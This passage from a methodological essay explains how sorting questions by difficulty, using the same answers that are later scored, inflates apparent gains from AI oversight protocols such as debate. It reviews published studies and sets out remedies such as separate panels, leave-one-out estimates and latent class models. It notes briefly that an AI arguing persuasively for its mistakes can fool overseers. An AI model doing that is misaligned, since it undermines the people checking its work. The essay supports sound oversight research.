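The size of the contrast isn't informative either, because splitting any spread-out set of numbers near the middle produces a large Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. It is about 2.65 for a bell curve and 3.46 for numbers spread evenly over a range, and neither has two distinct groups. Yagubyan reports a d of 2.96, which falls between these values, and takes it as a sign that the instability is concentrated in certain questions. The individual flip rates are better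 evidence of concentration. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, but did so more than 20% of the time on another 8.

The paper also reports that a majority vote needs one verdict on easy questions and 15 on hard ones to match the result of all 50 verdicts 90% of the time. The figure for easy questions mostly follows from the cut-off, since a judge with a flip rate below 10% agrees with its own majority more than 90% of the time. The figure for hard questions is more useful, because a researcher with a fixed budget can reasonably use it to decide where to collect more verdicts without knowing why those questions are unstable.

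Comparing task categories avoids the circularity, because a task's category doesn't depend on the judges' verdicts. Coding, writing and reasoning tasks had higher flip rates than knowledge and role-play tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant for either judge. Category accounted for about 31% of the variation in flip rates, but sorting 29 questions into ten categories at random would account for about 32% of the variation in their average flip rates. The figure expected by chance would be lower if the calculation treated the two judges' flip rates separately, so there may be some real effect, but the study is too small to establish it.

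### Tiers set by the models being ranked

CMiLBench is a set of 24,663 test items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank 14 language models, and uses the same models' results to sort the items into five difficulty tiers. For multiple-choice and similar tasks, an item's tier depends on how many of the models answered it correctly. The researchers report that scores fall steadily from the easiest tier to the hardest, and say this shows that the tiers capture the complexity of the tasks.

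The average score has to fall, because the number of correct answers defines the tiers. The table shows the range of average accuracy that each tier allows, and what would happen if all questions were equally hard and each model had an independent 50% chance of answering each one correctly.

| Tier | Models that answer correctly | Average accuracy the tier allows | Accuracy if all questions are equally hard |
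|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 12 to 14 | 86% to 100% | 87% |
| Easy | 9 to 11 | 64% to 79% | 68% |
| Medium | 6 to 8 | 43% to 57% | 50% |
| Hard | 3 to 5 | 21% to 36% | 32% |
| Very hard | 0 to 2 | 0% to 14% | 13% |

Identical questions would thus produce the same steady decline. The real questions surely differ in difficulty, and with 14 models the tiers probably reflect much of that difference, but the decline isn't evidence that they do.

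The open-source models' scores of 3 to 12 points on the very hard tier, which Li, Cao and colleagues describe as a collapse, are also hard to interpret. If all 14 models guessed on four-option questions, they would score about 11% on the questions that at most two of them answered correctly. Selecting questions that most models got wrong can therefore be enough to produce scores far below the 25% chance level. The comparison is rough because the published scores combine multiple-choice questions with translation and other tasks.

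The researchers also found that the commercial models' advantage grew from a factor of 1.2 on easy items to 2.8 on very hard ones. They suggest that scale and alignment training mainly help with complex reasoning. This may be true, but the way the tiers are defined also makes this pattern more likely. Six of the 14 models are commercial and eight are open-source. At least nine models answer an easy multiple-choice item correctly, so at least three of them must be open-source, which limits the average commercial advantage to a factor of 2.7. On a very hard item, all eight open-source models can be wrong, so the advantage has no limit.

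Open-ended questions add further circularity because two of the 14 ranked models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also scored the answers, and those scores determined the tiers. If either model scored its own style of answer too generously, the bias would affect both its rank and the apparent difficulty of the questions.

The tiers still describe reasonably well where these 14 models fail, and they become more useful when someone tests a 15th. The new model's answers did not influence the tiers, so a decline in its scores from the easier tiers to the harder ones would be evidence that the tiers measure something that applies beyond the original group. Some studies are designed so that the answers being scored don't affect the difficulty estimates. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which tests whether a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones,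 measures each question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it.

### When a circular breakdown is harmless

A circular breakdown accurately records the judgments it came from. Researchers can use it to list the questions that most overseers missed, look for a common cause in the transcripts, and choose questions for a second round. They go wrong when they treat the size of the gap between strata as a finding, expect it to recur with new overseers, or subtract a score whose judgments were used to define the strata from one whose judgments weren't.

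By Kriegeskorte and colleagues' criterion, selection is harmless if, without the effect under study, the result would be independent of how researchers selected the data. A claim that a protocol helps more on hard questions fails this criterion if researchers used the unaided baseline to define "hard", because even a useless protocol would then appear to help more on those questions.

Scoring overseers separately on questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong usually meets the criterion. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's answers determined the group, so a human rater's lucky guess couldn't move a question between groups, and the human scores in each group are not circular. Sonnet's own scores would be circular, because they are 100% in one group and 0% in the other by definition.

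Splitting people's answers by whether they were right before a debate is riskier, because accuracy can only rise in the group that started out wrong and only fall in the group that started out right. If people guessed at random after a debate about a two-option question, accuracy would rise from 0% to 50% in the first group and fall from 100% to 50% in the second. A rise among people who started out wrong therefore isn't, on its own, evidence that the debate helped them. It is still useful to report how many people switched in each direction, since this shows how often the debate corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

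## How can difficulty be estimated without this circularity?

To avoid circularity, researchers have to sort the questions by difficulty without using the answers they are about to score. They can use other people's answers, features of the questions, or a statistical model that estimates ability and difficulty together. Most of these methods also need a trustworthy answer key.

### A separate panel

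The most direct method is to recruit a panel of people who answer every question but never serve as overseers. They come from the same population as the overseers and get the same options, time limit and tools, but work without the protocol. Their answers determine the strata, and the scores come only from the overseers' answers.

The panel can't also serve as the unaided baseline. Luck in its answers affected which questions were classed as hard, so comparing its scores with the aided overseers' would reintroduce the false uplift. Researchers therefore need a second unaided group, which makes this the most expensive method. On 200 questions, five panelists add 1,000 judgments, or about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. But researchers know the strata before the experiment starts, so they can balance easy and hard questions across conditions.

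The method assumes that the same questions are hard for the panel and for the overseers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when the populations differ. It compares AI models' accuracy on 339 questions from South Korea's college entrance exam with the error rates of students nationwide. The students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy, and only 18% when the models used extra computation to answer. The nationwide group is large enough that its results contain almost no sampling noise. Most of the unexplained variation therefore probably reflects real differences in which questions are hard for students and for models, and a larger panel of students wouldn't help.

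### Splitting the overseers

Researchers who can't afford a panel can randomly divide the overseers into two groups. They sort the questions by difficulty using the first group's unaided answers and score the second group, then swap the groups and average the results. This requires no extra judgments, but each sort uses only half the answers. With 12 unaided answers per question and the earlier example of a = b = 2, reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.60. More questions land in the wrong stratum, so real differences between strata look smaller.

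Splitting also lets researchers estimate reliability. The correlation r between the two groups' scores across questions estimates the reliability of one group's scores, and 2r/(1 + r) estimates the reliability of both groups' answers combined. If r is 0.60, the second estimate is 0.75.

The result of a single split depends partly on who is in which group. Twelve people can form two groups of six in 462 ways, so researchers can average over all of them. This makes the result less arbitrary but doesn't add data. The method also requires the groups to make independent errors, so overseers shouldn't discuss the questions with one another.

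### Leave-one-out difficulty

Leave-one-out difficulty makes better use of the same answers. For each overseer, researchers sort the questions by difficulty using only the other overseers' answers. With 12 unaided overseers, each sort uses 11 answers per question instead of six, which gives a reliability of 0.73.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* applies this method to four AI models on nine question sets. Each question's difficulty for a model is measured by the share of the other three models that solved it, which gives four strata. The researchers measured how often a model had more confidence in a correct attempt than in an incorrect one, which would be 50% by chance. The models' stated confidence ranked these pairs correctly about 77% of the time across all questions and 74% within strata. A new method that uses a model's record of past successes and failures scored 84% across all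 questions and 79% within strata. Controlling for difficulty reduced its lead over stated confidence from 8 points to 5.

Within each stratum, every question was solved by the same number of other models. Three answers are a noisy measure of difficulty, so each stratum still mixes easier and harder questions, although the researchers say that difficulty is constant within it. Some of the remaining 5-point lead may come from these differences in difficulty.

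Under leave-one-out, the same question can fall in different strata for different overseers. Suppose 12 overseers guess on two-option questions, and a question counts as hard for an overseer if at most five of the other 11 were right. If six of the 12 were right, the question is hard for those six, because only five of the others were right, and easy for the six who were wrong, because six of the others were right. The question therefore adds six correct answers to the hard stratum and six wrong answers to the easy one.

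Leave-one-out removes the bias by dividing the answers to evenly split questions between the strata. Questions with five or fewer correct answers count as hard for every overseer, and the overseers score only 35% on them, purely through bad luck. The correct answers from the split questions raise the hard stratum's score to 50%, the overseers' true accuracy. If researchers dropped the split questions or assigned each to a single stratum, the bias would return.

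Even when an answerer is left out of its own difficulty estimate, the estimate depends on how the others are weighted. *FinExam-10K* (2026) evaluates 17 models on 10,198 financial questions and sets the difficulty bands for each model using the other 16. When the bands are instead based on all 17 models, the same answers produce 1,347 hard questions if every model has equal weight and 1,727 (28% more) if three groups of models have equal weight.

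Researchers also have to account for the dependence between judgments of the same question. Suppose 12 overseers judge each of 100 questions in a stratum, and the questions' true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Treating the 1,200 judgments as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points, but the correct margin for generalizing to similar questions is 4.0 points. Leave-one-out difficulty estimates add further dependence, because each overseer's answer helps determine the question's stratum for the other overseers.

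The remedy is to cluster the errors by question. Researchers draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the judgments on each one, and recalculate the result. The spread of the results over a thousand such draws shows the uncertainty.

### Features fixed before anyone answers

An overseer's luck can't affect a question's length, subject or number of reasoning steps, because these are fixed before anyone answers. Sorting questions by such a feature takes very little effort, but it works only if the feature predicts difficulty for the overseers in the experiment.

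Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, sort the questions in Bio-VQA, a set of questions about images of living things, by difficulty. When the task is to identify an organism, a question is easy if the organism is in the most common third of the source collection and hard if it is in the rarest third. This is meant to separate organisms that a model has seen often from those it has barely seen. The answers of the 18 evaluated models do not affect these difficulty ratings.

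In another Bio-VQA task, models judge whether two photographs show the same animal. The hard pairs are different animals that look alike and photographs of one animal that look different. A vision model that was not being evaluated measured the similarity. Seventeen of the 18 evaluated models scored below chance on these pairs, so this tier does contain questions that are hard for them. It probably works because Rayeed and colleagues built it around a specific mistake, judging identity by general appearance.

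A count of reasoning steps was much less useful in Pall (2026), *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*. Pall labeled 406 questions about Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by how many steps they required. Accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard for only three of 12 models. About two would show that order by chance if the labels were unrelated to accuracy, since three tiers can be ordered six ways. With only 64 hard questions, noise could have hidden small differences, but labels this weak are a poor basis for strata.

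The entrance exam questions give a milder example. The points that examiners assigned explained 15% of the variation in the models' average accuracy, while the students' error rates explained 27%. With extra computation, the figures were 5% and 18%. The students' error rates were more informative than the examiners' points, even though the models were the ones being tested.

A preset feature also controls only for the part of difficulty it captures. In Pan and Pan's arithmetic tasks, the number of editable operations accounted for only 22% of the selection gap in a run with a second model, about half its share in the main run.

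Researchers should choose the feature before they see any scores, since picking whichever one fits the overseers' answers best would bring the circularity back.

### Joint models of ability and difficulty

A joint model estimates the overseers' abilities and the questions' difficulties from the same table of answers. The Rasch model does this by subtracting difficulty from ability. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, multiplies ability by easiness instead. Overseer j judges question i correctly with probability

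P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ)).

Here αⱼ is the overseer's ability. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) explains that a positive value means useful expertise, zero means the person can't tell the two options apart, and a negative value means a misunderstanding. The other parameter, βᵢ, is never negative and measures how easy the question is. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) calls it difficulty, although a higher value makes a capable person more likely to be right.

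In GLAD, as β approaches zero, everyone's chance of being right approaches 50%. This suits two-option questions on which people guess. But GLAD can't represent a question that misleads most capable people, because it gives anyone with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right.

With more than two options, GLAD assumes that people who answer incorrectly are equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) calls this assumption unrealistic, and it fails for questions with one tempting distractor. The 50% floor also remains with four options, even though random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

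A small example shows what GLAD adds to a raw score. Suppose we know the answer key and have used answers to other questions to estimate overseer A's ability at 2 and B's and C's at 1. On a chemistry question, A and B are right and C is wrong. On a history question, B and C are right and A is wrong. Both questions have a raw score of 67%.

The best-fitting β is the value at which the abilities of the people who were right add up to the total that the model predicts. Writing σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^−x), the predicted total is

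2 × σ(2β) + 1 × σ(β) + 1 × σ(β).

For the chemistry question, the abilities of A and B add up to 3. The formula gives 3 when β is about 0.76, which gives A an 82% chance of being right and B and C 68% each. For the history question, the abilities of B and C add up to 2. The formula gives 2 when β is 0, so everyone has a 50% chance. GLAD rates the history question as much harder because the most able overseer got it wrong.

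The model doesn't remove the circularity by itself. If C had guessed right on the chemistry question, all three overseers would have been right, and the best-fitting β would have been infinite. In practice, researchers limit such estimates by assuming that extreme values are unlikely. One lucky answer can still move a question into the easy stratum and then raise C's score there.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by refitting the difficulty model without each overseer in turn. *GIM* (2026) does this for 47 model configurations. It estimates every question's difficulty from the other 46 configurations, then holds those difficulties fixed while scoring the one left out.

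The alternative is to avoid strata and fit a formula with one term for the protocol's effect and another for how that effect changes with difficulty. Researchers then base their conclusion on those two terms instead of on raw accuracy. This uses all the data, but only works if the formula is roughly right. A poorly chosen formula can seriously distort the results, as in the case where Kordi and colleagues found unsolvable questions in the middle of the difficulty scale.

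Joint models also need many overlapping answers. *Crowd Labeling* (2013) describes an extension of GLAD that reduces this need by predicting abilities and difficulties from preset features, such as a person's education. Researchers then have to choose the features and record them for every person and question.

### When overseers share mistakes

All the methods that use other answerers assume that, on equally difficult questions, one answerer's errors are independent of another's. A separate panel doesn't guarantee this, because the panelists and the overseers may have used the same misleading AI assistant.

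Suppose all the questions are equally hard and the assistant is right on half of them. Suppose also that people follow its answer 60% of the time and otherwise guess between two options. They are right 80% of the time when the assistant is right and 20% when it is wrong. If the strata were based on the accuracy of a large panel of these people, nearly all the questions the assistant got wrong would be in the hard stratum. Overseers using the same assistant would score about 20% on the hard questions and 80% on the easy ones. If they used an assistant whose mistakes were unrelated to the first assistant's, they would score 50% on both.

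The strata in this example correctly describe how difficult the questions are for people who use that assistant. They don't measure difficulty for people in general, which would have to be estimated with a panel that works without AI.

Leave-one-out estimates are still circular when AI models come from the same family. Suppose four models each have a 50% chance on every question, but two of them always give the same answer. When researchers leave out one of the pair, the other still helps sort the questions. If a question counts as hard when at most one of the three remaining models is right, the left-out model will score 25% on hard questions and 75% on easy ones, the same false gap that would appear if it were one of the three models sorting the questions.

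Real models from the same family don't agree perfectly, so the effect is smaller, but it can affect published results. Two of the four models in *Confidence Comes from Experience* are Gemini models, so each helps set the other's strata. Leaving out the whole family would avoid this but would leave only two models to measure difficulty for each Gemini model. *GIM* has a larger pool of models, but if it includes the same model with several thinking settings, leaving out one setting isn't enough.

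Asking one model the same question repeatedly produces even stronger dependence. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) collected 52,500 judgments from seven AI models, with ten judgments per question in each condition. On the balanced part of their data, ten judgments from one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so ten runs of a single AI judge can't substitute for ten overseers.

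### When the answer key also comes from the judgments

Oversight matters most on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Without an answer key, researchers have to infer the right answers from the same judgments they want to score. Dawid and Skene proposed a way to do this in 1979, and *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) credits them with being the first to use the EM algorithm for it.

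Their approach, a latent class model, treats the true answer as a hidden category. Suppose overseers accept or reject an AI's answers. Each overseer has a false acceptance rate (how often they accept wrong answers) and a false rejection rate (how often they reject right ones). The algorithm can start with the majority verdict as a provisional answer key and estimate each overseer's error rates against it. It then recalculates how likely each of the AI's answers is to be right, giving more weight to accurate overseers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

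This works best when the categories mean the same thing on every question, as "accept" and "reject" do. Option A on one multiple-choice question is unrelated to option A on another, so error rates by option letter would mostly reflect a preference for certain positions.

GLAD can infer an answer key too. If A, B and C have abilities of 2, 1 and 1, as before, and only A accepts an answer, A's vote balances the other two. GLAD then gives the answer a 50% chance of being right, while a majority vote would reject it. *OpinionRank* (2021) reports a simulation with easy and hard images in which GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images and majority vote mislabeled 11.2%. But simulated labelers usually make independent errors, so GLAD may help real groups less.

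Dawid and Skene's model assumes that overseers' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Differences in difficulty break this assumption. Suppose half of the AI's wrong answers contain obvious errors, which each overseer accepts 10% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which each accepts 70% of the time. The average false acceptance rate is 40%. If errors were independent, five overseers would all accept a wrong answer 0.4⁵, or 1%, of the time. Instead, they all accept one 8.4% of the time, nearly always because the error is subtle. The model will tend to label these answers as right and overestimate the overseers' accuracy.

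Adding a difficulty term helps when overseers partly disagree, but no model can detect a unanimous wrong answer from the judgments alone. If all 12 overseers accept an answer, the data look the same whether they recognized a correct answer or all made the same mistake. If they all made the same mistake, the question will also look easy, since everyone agrees with the inferred answer key.

The ambiguity can extend to a whole data set. Suppose 70% of an AI's answers are right, and overseers accept 20% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the right ones. The same judgments would result if only 30% of the answers were right, and overseers accepted 90% of the wrong ones and rejected 80% of the right ones. Researchers choose between these explanations by assuming that overseers accept right answers more often than wrong ones. That assumption may be false when an AI argues persuasively for its mistakes.

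*Confidence Comes from Experience* tested consensus as a substitute for the answer key by replacing the correct answers in a model's record of past performance with the model's own majority answers. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, the model's confidence was 13 to 25 points higher than with the real key.

#### How much a better model helps

Zhang and Martinez tested whether a latent class model works when difficulty is unequal. Their AI judges decided whether a response to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. In one condition, the judges had no reference and had to solve the problem themselves. The statistical models didn't use the human labels that showed which verdicts were right.

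The standard model assumes independent errors, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations of judge, condition and question set. Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a beta-binomial latent class model, in which a judge's error rate varies from question to question. On the balanced question set, the new model's intervals contained the true value in 19 of 21 cases. But they were 53 points wide on average, compared with 4 points for the standard model, so the judgments still gave only a rough estimate of the error rate.

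The new model also needs at least five judgments per question to estimate how strongly those judgments agree. In seven of the 42 combinations, all without reference answers, the judges accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones. The model assumes that judges accept right responses more often, so it ranked the responses in those combinations in the wrong order.

Asking the judges how hard each question was didn't solve the problem. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, correlated with their error rates at only 0.18 to 0.31. Excess variance is the variation beyond what independent errors would produce. Including the ratings removed between 0% and 35% of it, and less than 15% for four of the six models with usable results. The judges rated almost everything as easy, and one gave all 250 questions a 1 or a 2.

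A few expert labels helped more, at least with averages. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true label for 10% of the questions, the typical error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 12 points to 3. In the seven combinations where the basic assumption failed, it fell from 27 points to 4. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the labeled sample matched the true proportions of right and wrong responses. In most cases, the labels didn't improve the ranking of individual responses. Researchers without an answer key can therefore use a small expert sample to estimate how often overseers are right overall, but the sample is unlikely to produce reliable strata.

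### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Main assumption | Extra cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate panel | Panel and overseers find the same questions hard | About five more answers per question | The panel comes from a different population |
| Split overseers | The two groups make independent errors | None, but each sort uses half of the answers | Noisy strata hide real differences |
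| Leave-one-out | The left-out overseer's errors are independent of the others' | None, but the analysis is more complicated | Sibling models or a shared assistant bring the bias back |
| Preset features | The feature tracks difficulty for these overseers | Very low | The labels don't order accuracy |
| Joint model with a known key | The formula is roughly right | Many overlapping answers | Researchers sort by its estimates and score the same answers |
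| Joint model with an inferred key | Overseers do better than chance and make independent errors | At least five judgments per question and some expert labels | A shared mistake becomes the key |

Leave-one-out is probably the best choice for an experiment with 200 two-option questions, 12 overseers and a known answer key. For each question, researchers randomly assign six overseers to judge it unaided and six to judge it with the protocol. Each overseer judges 100 questions in each condition and never sees a question twice, for a total of 2,400 judgments. If the protocol is a debate, each aided overseer should read a separately generated debate, so that a single misleading one doesn't affect all six.

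For each question, the researchers leave out one of the six unaided overseers and use the other five to sort the question as easy or hard. A question is hard if at most three of the five are right. The researchers fix this cut-off before collecting any answers, and they don't use a simple majority because it would count too many questions as easy when overseers were only guessing. They then score the left-out overseer and the six aided overseers in the same stratum, so that the baseline and the aided score come from the same mix of questions. They repeat this for all six unaided overseers and average the results.

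Suppose the questions' true unaided accuracies average 75% and follow a beta distribution with a = 3 and b = 1. The hard stratum will then contain the equivalent of about 71 questions, with an unaided accuracy of 58%, and the easy stratum will contain the equivalent of about 129, with an accuracy of 84%. About 36 questions will have exactly four correct unaided answers and contribute to both strata. On average, a useless protocol will show no uplift in either stratum. If the researchers had used the same six answers both to sort the questions and to score them, calling a question hard when at most four were right, a useless protocol would have appeared to add 10 points on hard questions.

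With errors clustered by question, the 95% margin on uplift is about 7 points for hard questions and 4 for easy ones, if the protocol has little effect. The margin on the difference between the two uplifts is about 9 points. The experiment could therefore detect a difference between uplifts of 20 points on hard questions and 0 on easy ones, but not between uplifts of 8 and 3. These margins apply to new questions judged by the same 12 people. To generalize to other overseers, the researchers would also have to allow for differences between people, which they can estimate only roughly from 12.

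The researchers can check their analysis by treating one unaided answer per question as if it were aided, then running the full procedure with the other five as the unaided answers. The uplift should be close to zero in both strata. A clear pattern of gains on hard questions and losses on easy ones would mean that some answers are still affecting which stratum their question is assigned to.

If the budget allows 1,000 more judgments, a separate panel of five would sort the questions about as reliably as leave-one-out does here. It would also give each question a single stratum. If the panel answered a larger pool of questions, the researchers could choose 100 easy and 100 hard ones from it, which would reduce the margin of error on hard questions, where the experiment is least precise.
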